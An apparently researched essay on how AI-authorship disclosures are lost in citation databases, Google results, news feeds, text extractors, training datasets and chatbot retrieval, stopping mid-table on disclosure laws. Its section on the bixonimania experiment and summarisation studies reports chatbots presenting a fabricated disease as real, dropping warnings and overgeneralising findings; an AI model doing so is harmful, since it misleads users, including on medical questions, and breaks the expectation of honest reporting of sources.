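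Weaver and colleagues propose a list of 18 research tasks that could solve this. The list includes "Translation", "Quantitative data analysis" and "Drafting manuscript or abstract text". If publishers sent the chosen categories along with the free text, the historian's record could contain "Drafting manuscript or abstract text", and a record with no category would mean that the authors had declared no substantial use. Crossref's 2024 draft has no place for these categories, so the format would need a further addition.

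Publishers must also fill the field in, and their record with funding information is mixed. Crossref has had a funding field for years. A workshop report on Crossref's website cites a case study in which the American Chemical Society, the American Physical Society and the Royal Society of Chemistry supplied funding details for almost all their publications. Many other publishers, including some of the largest, did so for far fewer or none. Often the authors had named their funders in the acknowledgements, but the information didn't reach Crossref. Publishers would also have to send Crossref any AI statement in the acknowledgements, without pressure from funders who want credit.

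### What retractions suggest

Retractions are the closest comparison to AI disclosures that researchers have measured properly. A journal retracts an article when it finds the work unreliable, and publishes a notice explaining why. Like an AI disclosure, the notice gives important information about an article that readers may find somewhere other than the journal.

*Retracted Publications in Mental Health Literature* (Bakker and Riegelman, 2018) examined how 144 retracted articles on mental health appeared in several databases and on publishers' platforms. Only 10 were shown as retracted everywhere they were available. Readers of the other 134 could miss the retraction, depending on where they looked.

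A larger comparison, *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources* (Schneider, Lee and colleagues, 2023), combined the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science into one list of 49,924 publications that at least one source listed as retracted. For almost 30% of them, another source included the publication without marking it as retracted. Scopus lacked the mark for 32% of the listed items it covered, Crossref for 7% and Web of Science for 4%.

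These rates are approximate because the combined list included entries that were not retracted articles. Of the 201 entries the researchers checked by hand, 115 were retracted articles and 59 were retraction notices. A database that correctly left a notice unmarked would have been counted as having missed a retraction.

Crossref's own coverage of retractions improved because Retraction Watch, a news site, had spent years collecting them by hand. When Crossref bought the site's database in September 2023 and made it public, it listed about 43,000 retractions, while publishers had registered about 14,000 with Crossref. Since January 2025, Crossref has included this data, labeled as coming from Retraction Watch, in the service that other databases use to read its records, so they can now include retractions that publishers never reported.

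Some tools also warn the reader. Zotero compares the articles in a user's library with the Retraction Watch data and displays a notice if it finds a match, including when the user tries to cite a retracted article. It looks articles up by identifier, so the warning works even for a reference saved years before the retraction. The same approach would suit AI disclosures. If Crossref held the historian's statement under the article's DOI, a reference manager could fetch it for every reader who had saved the article, without any change to citation styles.

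Even good metadata needs separate rules for how to display it. In 2024, NISO published a recommended practice for retractions that covers how to create the metadata, pass it on and show it to readers, and who is responsible for each step. Journal rules for AI disclosure mostly cover only the first step, creating the metadata.

AI disclosures differ from retractions in several ways, some of which make AI disclosures easier to preserve. A retraction usually comes months or years after publication, when databases have already copied the original record and must receive an update to correct it. An AI disclosure normally exists on the day of publication, so it could be included in the first record that databases copy.

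The content of a disclosure is harder to standardise, though. Retraction is a binary decision made by the journal, whereas AI use comes in degrees and authors describe their own. A database that reduced the historian's sentence to a yes-or-no flag would put the historian's work in the same category as Rachel So's papers. A retraction also means that readers should not rely on the article, while an AI disclosure leaves that judgement to them. If reference managers displayed both with the same red warning, authors would have a strong reason to disclose less.

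The Retraction Watch approach would also be difficult to copy. Its compilers could look for published notices, which have their own titles and dates. Someone compiling AI disclosures would have to search each paper, as De Bie did for 152 mathematics preprints. Without a list of AI disclosures, nobody can calculate an equivalent of Scopus's 32% for them.

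## Keeping the disclosure in search results and news feeds

The same page can appear in search results with its AI disclosure for one reader and without it for another, because a search engine assembles a new result for each search. A citation database, by contrast, gives every reader the same few fields.

### How Google builds a result

An ordinary Google result consists mainly of a title link (the clickable headline) and a snippet below it. The rules for both also apply in Google News.

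Google's *Influencing your title links in search results* lists nine sources for the title link, including the page's `<title>` element (the name in the browser tab), the main visible heading, other prominent text and the wording of links from other pages. Google may change a title that is inaccurate or repetitive, and it cuts titles that are too wide for the screen, so a disclosure at the end of a long headline is cut first. If an editor adds "(AI-generated)" to the `<title>` element but not to the visible heading, Google may use the heading and omit the label, so the label should be in both.

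Google also advises against repeating the same text in every title on a site. A website that publishes only AI-written articles could put the disclosure in its name instead, since Google often shows the site's name separately.

According to *Control your snippets in search results*, Google's software takes most snippets from the page's own text and chooses them to fit the search, so different searches can produce different snippets. Google sometimes instead uses the meta description, a summary that the publisher writes in the page's code, if it describes the page more accurately. Google suggests including facts such as the author's name in the description, and one of its examples begins "Written by A.N. Author". A publisher could also write "Written by Claude, checked by the editor". Large sites can generate descriptions automatically, so their software could insert the disclosure wherever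 an editor has recorded AI use.

Structured data, a description of the page in a fixed format for software, is a less reliable place for a disclosure than the page's visible text. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Says Search Result Snippets Generated Primarily From Page Content* (2024) reports that Google corrected its guidance in January 2024 because the old wording wrongly implied that structured data and meta descriptions were the main sources of snippets. A disclosure that exists only in the page's code, such as the proposed `ai-disclosure` attribute, may never appear in a search result.

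Publishers can also keep part of a page out of snippets with the `data-nosnippet` attribute. A web developer who applies it to a box of routine notices would exclude any AI disclosure in that box. An editor could instead exclude everything except a disclosure in the first sentence, but then the snippet would no longer answer most searches and fewer people would visit the page.

### One page, two searches

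Suppose that the editor of the history website puts a disclosure in four places on the tide mill page:

- **Title:** "How Tide Mills Worked (AI-generated)"
- **Meta description:** "An AI-generated guide to tide mills, from the millpond to the grindstone"
- **First sentence:** "This AI-generated article explains how tide mills trapped water at high tide"
- **Footer:** "This article was generated by AI"

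One reader searches for "how did tide mills trap water". Another searches for "what were tide mill gates made of", which the third paragraph answers. The predictions in the table come from applying Google's published rules to these two searches, and Google's software could choose differently.

| Place | "how did tide mills trap water" | "what were tide mill gates made of" |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Shown | Shown |
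| Meta description | Possible, if Google prefers it to the page's text | Unlikely, because it does not mention gates |
| First sentence | Likely, because it closely matches the search | Unlikely, because the third paragraph is a better match |
| Footer | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

The first reader probably sees the disclosure twice, while the second sees it only in the title. Mentioning gates in the description would help with this search but not with one about millstones or rents, and no description can match every search.

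A disclosure that the editor adds later may take from a few days to a few weeks to appear, because Google has to visit the page again before it can update the title link.

### What image search shows

Google Images can read an AI disclosure from either the IPTC digital source type or a C2PA manifest in an image file's metadata. Google supports four values of the IPTC digital source type, which cover both fully and partly AI-generated pictures. It supports a C2PA manifest only if the signing product uses C2PA version 2.1 or later and its certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list. Google says it "may" show information from the manifest, so meeting these conditions does not guarantee a label.

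Publishers can lose the disclosure even when they follow Google's advice. They can use either IPTC metadata or structured data on the page to tell Google who made an image and how to license it. But the structured data that Google supports for images has no property for AI origin, so a publisher who uses only structured data leaves the disclosure out. Google also accepts that websites may strip metadata to make pages load faster, and recommends keeping at least the critical rights information, such as the creator, credit line and copyright notice. A developer who keeps only those three fields deletes the digital source type, which is the IPTC field that discloses AI origin.

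Google is stricter with shops. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI disclosure label* that Google Merchant Center, where shops list their products, has required the IPTC tag on AI-generated product images since February 2024. But a shop can add the tag correctly and still send Google an untagged copy if its website software removes the tag. Dobler (2026) warns in *Google verlangt bei KI-Produktbildern Metadaten* that whether WordPress keeps the tag when it shrinks an image depends on the server.

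Even if the metadata reaches Google, people have to look for it. Someone who sees the tide mill drawing in the search results must open it in the image viewer and then select "About this image". That panel can show when Google first found the picture, which other pages use it and what its metadata contains. Google warns users that it does not validate the metadata. If one person in ten opens the drawing and one in ten of those opens the panel, only 1% of those who saw it in the results will find the disclosure.

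Google added another method in May 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings AI Content Verification To Search* reports that users can select an image with Google Lens or Circle to Search and ask "Is this made with AI?", and Google will check the image for its own SynthID watermark. Google planned to add C2PA checks to Search in the following months. Engadget's *Google's Circle to Search feature* cautions that the answers may be less reliable for images from other companies' AI tools.

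Google once planned a more visible label. Dunton (2023) announced in *Get helpful context with About this image* that people would see labels on AI-generated images in Search. Google's documentation later told publishers that the IPTC tag made an image "eligible for display with an AI-generated label", a label that was still in development. Search Engine Journal found that Google had since deleted this passage without mentioning the deletion in its list of changes. Google still reads the tag but no longer promises a label in its guide for publishers.

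### AI pictures that lost their labels

404 Media's *Google Serving AI-Generated Images of Mushrooms Could Have 'Devastating Consequences'* documents a case in which an image's AI disclosure was lost in search results. The moderator of a mushroom forum on Reddit searched Google for *Coprinus comatus*, the shaggy ink cap. The first picture, in a box above the ordinary results, was AI-generated and looked nothing like the real mushroom. It came from the stock image site Freepik, which had put an "AI-generated" label above the image and repeated the disclosure in the description, but Google presented the picture as if it were real.

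Keeping the label would have warned people not to rely on the picture when deciding which mushrooms to eat, though it would not have corrected the other mistake on Freepik's page, the wrong species name.

In another case, the forum where an image was posted served as its disclosure. PetaPixel's *AI Image of Tiananmen Square's Tank Man Rises to the Top* (2023) reports that a Google search for "Tank Man", the protester in a famous 1989 photograph, brought up an AI-generated selfie of a man in front of a tank. The selfie came from a Reddit forum for Midjourney images, where visitors would have known that AI had made it. A search result that shows only the picture leaves out that context. Google removed the selfie from the top of the results.

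In October 2024, a widely shared screenshot showed 15 Google image results for "baby peacock", only four of them real, according to PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy* (2024). The screenshot is limited evidence of lost disclosures because it does not show how many of the other 11 images were labeled on their original pages.

Search inside a social media platform is different because the platform stores both the post and its label. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites a June 2025 audit by the research group AI Forensics, which looked at top search results for common hashtags unrelated to AI. About a quarter of the posts contained AI-generated content. Roughly half of that content on TikTok had a label, but less than a quarter on Instagram did, even counting AI hashtags in captions. Since these results didn't pass through another website's index, many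 of the labels may be missing because the creators never disclosed that they used AI.

### What news feeds pass on

Publishers often distribute articles through an RSS feed, a file that lists the latest ones for other software to read. A standard RSS entry has fields such as title, link, description, author, category and date, but none for AI use. A news sitemap, which helps Google find new articles, has even fewer fields: the publication's name and language, and the article's title and date.

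Some publishers put the whole article in the feed. The feed then includes a disclosure in the first sentence, but it usually omits the page footer, as the machinery site's scraper did.

RSS lets publishers add their own fields, but these work only if the receiving service reads them. Microsoft's news site MSN does not read them. *Feed content specifications in MSN Partner Hub* rules out custom mapping, so publishers cannot tell MSN to treat a field they invented as an AI disclosure.

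MSN has its own AI flag instead, but Microsoft gives conflicting instructions about it. *MSN feed submission and authentication* says publishers "must flag" text, images and video made with AI assistance, but *MSN AI content policy* strongly recommends disclosure while describing it as "not currently required". A publisher who flags all AI-assisted content complies with both.

Apple News requires publishers to add a machine-readable label to the metadata of articles written by or with AI, and says that they should also name AI in the byline, where readers can see it. It exempts articles that a journalist composed and checked, even if AI helped with research, editing or the headline.

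The metadata field `contentGenerationType` can hold "syndicated" for a story from a news agency or "AI" for one made with AI. The field holds only one value, so if a story is both, Apple tells publishers to enter "AI" and to state both facts in the article and its byline.

Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles in Google's phone app, typically shows a picture, a headline and the publisher's name. Readers see the feed without typing a search, so writing an article's first sentence to match a search doesn't help the publisher there. The headline is the safest place for a disclosure in Discover.

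In February 2024, South Korea's largest web portal, Naver, began putting its own notice at the top and bottom of articles that news outlets produce automatically, according to Asia Business Daily's *"AI-Generated Articles"... Naver Adds Separate Labels to News*. Readers who stop halfway still see the notice, wherever the outlet put its own. But the wording refers to an "automated generation algorithm", which may mean less to some readers than "AI".

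Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the AI notices on news publishers' pages with those on the same articles in MSN, Apple News or Discover. The feed formats make it likely that some notices are lost, especially those in footers, but how often this happens is unknown.

### A disclosure that Google writes itself

For advertisements, Google writes the disclosure instead of copying it from another page. In July, *Expanding AI transparency in ads* (Sharma, 2026) announced a "How this ad was made" panel, which tells people whether AI created or edited an ad on Search, YouTube or Discover. Google adds the disclosure automatically when advertisers use its own AI tools. Advertisers who use other tools have to declare the AI use themselves.

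People reach the panel through a three-dot menu on the ad, so this disclosure is almost as hard to find as the one in "About this image". In some places, Google also puts a label directly on the ad. Google's *AI Transparency in ads* lists the European Union, India and New York as examples of places that require disclosure. Schwartz (2026) reported a new version of the label in *Google AI Disclosure* on 2 December 2026: "AI Disclosure: Ad created or edited with AI." This wording doesn't distinguish an entirely AI-generated video from a photograph with an AI-edited background.

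The panel appears only if Google has a record of AI use. When the panel is missing, viewers cannot tell whether the advertiser used no AI or used it without declaring it. Google's systems for large advertisers record the difference. Rijo describes a field that starts unset and that the advertiser can change to `IS_SYNTHETIC` or `NOT_SYNTHETIC`, but never back to unset. Showing viewers the `NOT_SYNTHETIC` value would make a missing disclosure easier to interpret, although Google would be relying on the advertiser's word.

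According to Google's *AI labeling regulations* (2026), these labels can also appear on other websites where Google places ads, if the ads were bought through Google's own services. Google's tools for websites that sell ad space do not add AI labels, so an ad bought through another company's service needs a label from somewhere else.

A label inside an ad's picture or video avoids this problem because every website that shows the ad also shows the label. Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) permits such labels and exempts them from its usual rules against text overlays and watermarks.

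### Are there good reasons to leave it out?

Limited space is a weak reason to omit AI labels from image results, because search engines already add badges to them. Google puts a "Licensable" badge on some pictures, and Kagi adds a small badge to thumbnails that are likely to be AI-generated and lets users filter those images. Space is a reasonable concern for text results, where a label takes room from the words that answer the search.

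Search engines cannot verify most disclosures, and a misleading label can harm an honest photographer. When Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label in May 2024, its software applied it to genuine photographs that people had retouched with AI tools. After photographers complained, Meta changed the wording to "AI info".

But Meta's software inferred AI use, whereas a search engine could repeat the publisher's label and name the source, for example "Labelled AI-generated by Freepik". Google already shows publishers' image credits without validating them, and it accepts advertisers' declarations about AI. The mushroom picture needed no detection, because its source page already had a label.

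Publishers might also try to attract readers by falsely labeling AI-generated content as human-made, though they would seldom gain from falsely labeling content as AI-generated. Le Hegaret (2026) points out in *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* that there is no way to guarantee that a machine did not generate a piece of content. A search engine could therefore show declarations of AI use and ignore declarations of human authorship.

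This would still put honest publishers at a disadvantage if readers avoided labelled results, since competitors could hide their AI use. Ranking rules can increase that disadvantage. By default, Kagi lowers the position of images from websites with a high proportion of AI content, which gives a site that mixes AI images with photographs a reason not to draw attention to the AI ones. Google's guidance, which 404 Media quotes in its article on the Tank Man selfie, puts the quality of content ahead of how it was produced. That is a reason not to demote a good AI-written article, but readers can still benefit from knowing that AI wrote it.

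Google's treatment of advertisements suggests that legal pressure matters more than limited space or doubts about verification. Given the same declaration from an advertiser, Google may put a label on the ad where local rules require it, but elsewhere only add an entry behind a menu.

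## What scrapers and AI summaries do to a disclosure

Search results and news feeds mostly repeat a publisher's own words, but a chatbot writes a new answer, often from pages that other software has already copied, stripped down and cut into pieces. Any of these steps can remove a disclosure.

Chatbots get text from web pages in two ways. In training, a developer gathers billions of pages into a dataset, and the model learns patterns from the text. The model keeps no reliable link between a fact and its source page, so its answers will rarely repeat that page's disclosure, even if the dataset included it. In search, software finds pages relevant to a user's question and adds their text to the model's input. The answer is more likely to include a disclosure this way, because the input can contain the source's exact words.

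Both routes usually begin with a scraper and with text extraction, the step that keeps a page's main text and discards the rest.

### How extraction tools find the main text

A web page's code contains the article along with menus, adverts, cookie notices and links to other stories. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compared three free tools that developers use to separate the article from the rest.

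| Tool | How it picks the main text | Training datasets built with it |
|---|---|---|
| jusText | Splits the page into blocks and judges each by its length, its share of links and how many common words it has | Nemotron-CC |
| trafilatura | Applies rules about page structure, with other tools such as jusText as a fallback | FineWeb, RefinedWeb |
| resiliparse | Applies simpler and faster rules to the page's code | DCLM |

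The history website's footer, "This article was generated by AI", looks like clutter by most of these tests because it is short and next to links. Trafilatura's documentation describes the main content as the part usually displayed in the centre of the page, without sidebars, header or footer. *CompiledXpaths*, a Docs.rs page documenting a Rust version of trafilatura, lists navigation, footers and adverts among the elements to remove. A stricter "precision" mode removes more.

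Hidden labels are also lost. According to Trafilatura's *Core functions*, the tool returns plain text without metadata or images by default. It therefore drops a page-wide `ai-disclosure` tag and any disclosure in the alt text, the written description of a picture in the page's code.

These tools are good at extracting an article's main text. *PACE* (2026), which presents a system that learns separate extraction rules for each publisher, calls trafilatura the strongest of the scalable, non-manual tools in its test of article text. *Dripper* (2025) uses a small language model to pick out the main text. It also compares two models, one trained on text from Dripper and the other on text from trafilatura, and the one trained on Dripper's text scored about 1% higher. Neither test checks whether the tools keep disclosures. If the reference copy of an article leaves out the footer, a tool that keeps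 the footer scores lower, even if the footer contains the disclosure.

### One page with six notices

Firefox's reader view uses software called Readability to strip a web page down to its article. Readability relies partly on the names that web developers give to parts of the page. Firefox's source code, which can be searched on Searchfox, shows that Readability treats a part as unlikely to be content if its name contains a word such as "banner", "footer", "header", "menu" or "sidebar". An older copy of the code, stored by Chromium, the project behind the Chrome browser, also counts words such as "article", "content" and "text" in a part's favor and words such as "footnote", "meta" and "promo" against it.

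A cautious editor might put six notices on the tide mill page. The predictions below follow from those lists, though Readability's output also depends on factors such as how much text and how many links each part contains.

| Notice | Part of the page | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Some articles on this site are by AI" | `banner` | Removed |
| "How Tide Mills Worked (AI-generated)" | Page title | Kept |
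| "This AI-generated article explains how tide mills trapped water at high tide" | `article-text` | Kept |
| "Claude wrote the paragraph about gates" | `footnote` | Uncertain |
| "How we use AI" | `sidebar` | Removed |
| "This article was generated by AI" | `footer` | Removed |

Older versions of Readability would discard the footnote at once because their list of unlikely names includes "foot", which matches "footnote". Newer versions list "footer" instead, so the footnote isn't removed in this first step.

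Small differences in naming also affect other notices. A box called `ai-disclosure-banner` matches the list of unlikely names, but one called `ai-disclosure` does not. In the older copy, a name that contains "article" or "main" exempts a part from the first cut, so `article-footer` would survive a cut that removes `footer`. The web developer who chose these names years ago probably never considered AI labels, and the editor who writes the notice may not know the names.

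A reader view can also drop a disclosure in the byline. According to the documentation in Chromium's copy of Readability, the tool takes details such as the author from the page's structured data first, if there is any. If that data names only the editor, the reader view may show only the editor as author, even though the visible byline reads "By Claude and the editor". A publisher who credits an AI should therefore do so in both the byline and the structured data.

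In the reader view, a person might not see the footer even on the original history website.

### From web pages to training datasets

The choice of tool affects which pages enter a dataset, as well as which parts of each page. Li and colleagues ran all three tools on the same pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, then applied the same quality filter and removed duplicates. Of the pages that survived with at least one tool, only 39% survived with more than one. One company's training data could therefore include the tide mill article with a label in its title, while another's lacks the article altogether. The researchers counted pages rather than notices, so their figures do not show how often a label survives.

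They suggest combining the output of several tools, which gave them up to 71% more text. When more than one version of a page survives, their method keeps one, chosen either at random or in a fixed order that favours the tool with the highest yield. That choice determines whether the page's disclosure is kept.

Some older datasets, including C4 and Dolma, used Common Crawl's own plain-text extracts, which contain more leftover menus and footers. A disclosure in a footer is more likely to survive in these extracts, but later filters could still remove it. C4's creators kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, so "This article was generated by AI" would have been removed if it had no full stop.

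Removing duplicates can also remove the disclosure. The history website's page and the machinery site's copy differ by a few words out of 1,200, so software that looks for near-duplicates will probably match them and delete one. Nothing about the match favours the labelled version. If three sites have copied the article without its label and the software keeps one of the four pages at random, the labelled page has a 25% chance of being kept.

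Image datasets usually pair a picture with its alt text. LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion such pairs, contains links to the pictures, not the pictures themselves. Its users download them with a program such as img2dataset, which by default shrinks each picture to 256 pixels across and saves it as a new file. For the tide mill drawing, this would mean:

- The pixels stay, at about a tenth of their original width, with whatever remains of a watermark.
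- The signed manifest, the digital source type and any caption under the picture are lost.
- The alt text stays, because it becomes the picture's description in the dataset.

An editor can give the disclosure its best chance of staying with the image by changing the alt text from "Drawing of a tide mill" to "AI-generated drawing of a tide mill". The disclosure may still be lost because some developers replace alt text with new descriptions that a model generates from the pixels alone.

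### Three passages out of twenty

A chatbot that searches for sources often reads only parts of them. Its software cuts each document into passages, stores them and retrieves the few that best match a question.

Imagine that the history website publishes a 6,000-word report on restoring tide mills, which ends with the sentence "This report was generated by AI". The software cuts it into 20 passages of 300 words, and the disclosure is in the last one. For each question, the model reads three passages. If the software picked them at random, the chance of including the last one would be

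3 ÷ 20 = 15%.

Choosing passages by relevance usually gives a lower figure. A common method turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The disclosure is six words, or 2% of its passage, so the other 294 words almost entirely determine how close the match is. At the end of a report, those words are often references and contact details, which match few questions about timber or tides.

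The last passage may match many questions and do better than 15% if it is a conclusion that sums up the whole report. It would also rank highly if someone asked whether AI wrote the report, but most people who ask that already suspect it did.

Repeating the disclosure helps. The table assumes that the software's choice of passages has nothing to do with which ones carry the label.

| Passages with the disclosure | Chance that the model reads at least one |
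|---|---|
| 1 of 20 | 15% |
| 2 of 20 | 28% |
| 5 of 20 | 60% |
| 10 of 20 | 89% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% |

Few publishers would repeat a disclosure 20 times in a report, but search software could store it with every passage, which would add 120 words to a 6,000-word document. Using larger passages also helps. A chatbot that opens the full page will receive the disclosure unless text extraction has already removed it.

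The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that keeps a public database of AI incidents, comes close to labelling every passage. Its *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* has "[AI generated]" at the end of the summary and at the end of the paragraph explaining why the event counts as an incident. Each label is part of its paragraph, so it remains in a plain-text copy of the page, but someone who quotes only the first sentence of the summary would lose it.

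### The bixonimania experiment

The experiment in the OECD's entry is a well-documented case of chatbots repeating a source without its warning. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, in which too much blue light from screens supposedly turned people's eyelids pink. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in a chatbot's answers.

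In early 2024 her team put two blog posts on Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, a server for research that has not been peer reviewed. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) appeared on 26 April, and *Bixonimania* (2024) on 6 May. The lead author was the fictional Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, whose name translates roughly as "lying loser". Both papers contained warnings, but not in the parts that are most widely copied.

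| Part of the paper | 26 April preprint | 6 May preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Title | No warning | A pun, "r-BS design" |
| Abstract | Describes the disease as real | Describes the disease as real, but mentions skin types "Q and Z", which do not exist |
| Methods | "fictional individuals" | "Fifty made-up individuals" |
| Results | "this entire paper is made up" | "made-up individuals" |
| Funding | The Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation | The same foundation |

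Accounts of the experiment tend to merge the two papers. Only the April preprint states outright that the whole paper is invented, and its conclusions also refer to the disease's "fictional nature". The May preprint discloses that its participants were made up but does not directly state that the disease was.

*Nature* reported what happened next in *Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (April 2026), by Chris Stokel-Walker. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* repeats several of the answers that chatbots gave in April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to too much exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some questions named the disease, while others described only discoloured eyelids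 and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that when she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, then suggested bixonimania after ruling those out.

For most of April 2024 neither preprint was online, so many of the chatbots' answers that month could have come only from the blog posts. This complicates the usual account, in which the chatbots read the preprints and ignored the warnings. Those answers probably relied on live search, because developers normally take months to train and release a model. No one has published a record of what each chatbot retrieved. A chatbot may have read only an abstract, read the warning and left it out, or never retrieved a page with a warning.

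*Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) is a clearer case. This study of 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* in November 2024. Its discussion includes the sentence "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure". (POM is periorbital melanosis, the medical name for dark circles.) The sentence cites the May preprint, but the only warning readers saw there was the "r-BS" in the reference list. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it, though she did not test this separately.

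*Cureus* retracted the article in March 2026, after *Nature* contacted the journal. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* quotes the retraction notice, which mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". Preprints.org withdrew the May preprint on 10 April 2026. Its notice for Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep's *Bixonimania* puts "Withdrawn:" at the start of the title, where a citation database or a search result can copy it. The original warnings had been in the body of the paper for almost two years.

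The lost notice concerned fabrication, not AI authorship, so the case is evidence about AI disclosures only by analogy. The analogy is strong in one way, because the preprints had their warnings in the methods, results and acknowledgements, and authors often put AI statements in similar places. Leaving out a fabrication notice also makes the answer false, whereas an AI-written article on tide mills may be entirely correct. There is little reason to expect software that loses the more important fabrication notice to keep an AI disclosure.

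The analogy is also weak because the team scattered its warnings through the text as jokes and wrote the rest to look credible. A plain sentence such as "AI wrote this article" might be less likely to get lost if a publisher who wants people to notice it puts it at the top of the page. Monperrus and colleagues describe a case that does involve AI authorship, in which one of Rachel So's papers ranked as Perplexity's top source for one query, but her biography was not a plain disclosure either.

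### What summaries leave out

In the bixonimania case, nobody knows whether the warnings reached the models. Studies of summaries avoid this problem because the researchers give the model the text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for conclusions that had become broader in three ways:

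- A statement about some people became a statement about a whole group, as when "75% of the patients improved" becomes "patients improve".
- A past result became a present fact, as when "reduced pain" becomes "reduces pain".
- A finding became a recommendation.

The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. For full articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by medical experts, so shortening a text does not have to broaden its claims.

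Claude's summaries were the closest to the originals, and those from three versions of Claude did not differ significantly from the abstracts. ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the newest in the study date from early 2025, and developers have replaced them several times since.

A change of tense is a small fault, and some readers would not count it as one, so the highest figures overstate the harm. Peters and Chin-Yee show that a model can leave out a qualification that was in its input, but they did not look for AI disclosures. An AI disclosure is probably easier to lose than "75% of the patients", because it is not part of the finding that the user asked the model to summarise.

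### Whether the sources help

A reader could still find a missing disclosure at the source if the answer links to it correctly. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31% of the answers, and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45%.

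A wrong link is worse for a disclosure than a dropped footer, because a reader who clicks it reaches a different article, which may have no AI label. However, the test covered broadcasters' own journalism and did not measure what happens to AI labels.

Retracted papers are a closer parallel, as they were for citation databases. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 articles that journals had retracted or that had raised similar concerns, repeating the request 30 times for each article. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model was small even then. A chatbot that looked up each paper in the Retraction Watch data, as Zotero does, would not have to depend on what it had learned in training.

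Chatbots also cite pages that other AI systems wrote. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, had cited Grokipedia nine times in its answers to more than a dozen questions. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its name in the citation partly serves as a disclosure for people who know what Grok is. Someone who reads only the answer can't tell from the text that the statement came from another AI system. If a website then quotes the answer and names ChatGPT as the source, its readers no longer see Grokipedia's name.

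### Newer models and better instructions

AI companies reply that their products are improving. Tangermann reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told *Nature* the company's technology had become better at providing "safe, accurate medical information". Some independent evidence supports the claim of improvement. The BBC's part of the broadcasters' test repeated a study from earlier in 2025, and the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first study to 37% in the second.

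The bixonimania case supports the companies less than it seems to. In March 2026 ChatGPT told *Nature* that the disease was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but a few days later it described the disease as real. After the *Nature* article appeared, several chatbots began answering correctly. By then, a search for the disease would find news stories about the hoax, so a chatbot could answer correctly without using a sentence in the results section of a preprint. Most AI-written articles will never get news coverage that exposes them.

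A chatbot's developer could also add an instruction, for example "If a source states that AI wrote it, mention this beside the citation". Nobody seems to have published a test of such an instruction, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with one that also told the model to work step by step and one that told it to avoid inaccuracies. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized all 100, 65 summaries had one with the plain request, 75 with the step-by-step request and 80 with the request for accuracy. Across the models they compared, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, while the step-by-step request made no significant difference.

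That result may not apply to disclosures, because "avoid inaccuracies" is vague and a model can follow it without keeping any particular detail. An instruction to repeat one specific kind of statement is easier to follow, and a developer can check whether the output includes that statement. The model's settings may also matter. In the same study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when the researchers set the models to choose their words as predictably as possible.

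Instructing a model to include a disclosure works only if the model receives the disclosure. In the tide mill report, the model has a 15% chance of receiving it. If the model then includes it half the time, the disclosure appears in 7.5% of answers. An instruction that always worked would raise that to 15%. Storing the disclosure with every passage would raise it to 50%, even if the model still included it only half the time.

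The software around the model could do better than either. Most chatbots that search the web already display the name and address of each source, and ordinary code, not the model, can produce that list. If the search store had a field for AI use, the same code could print "AI-generated, according to the publisher" next to the history website's name in every answer that cites it. To fill in the field, the scraper would have to look for the notice before the extraction tool removes the footer.

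## Who is legally required to keep a disclosure attached

Search engines, scrapers and chatbots usually break no law when they lose an AI disclosure. Recent laws require AI companies to create disclosures and some publishers to show them, but few rules require the services in between to keep them.

Four sets of rules address AI disclosures directly:

- China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025
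- India's amended rules for internet intermediaries, in force since 20 February 2026
- Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026
- California's AI Transparency Act, with a start date of 2 August 2026 for AI companies and 1 January 2027 for large platforms

The table gives the main duty of each role to create a disclosure, keep an existing one or show it to people.

| Role | EU | California | China | India |
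|---|---|---|---|---|
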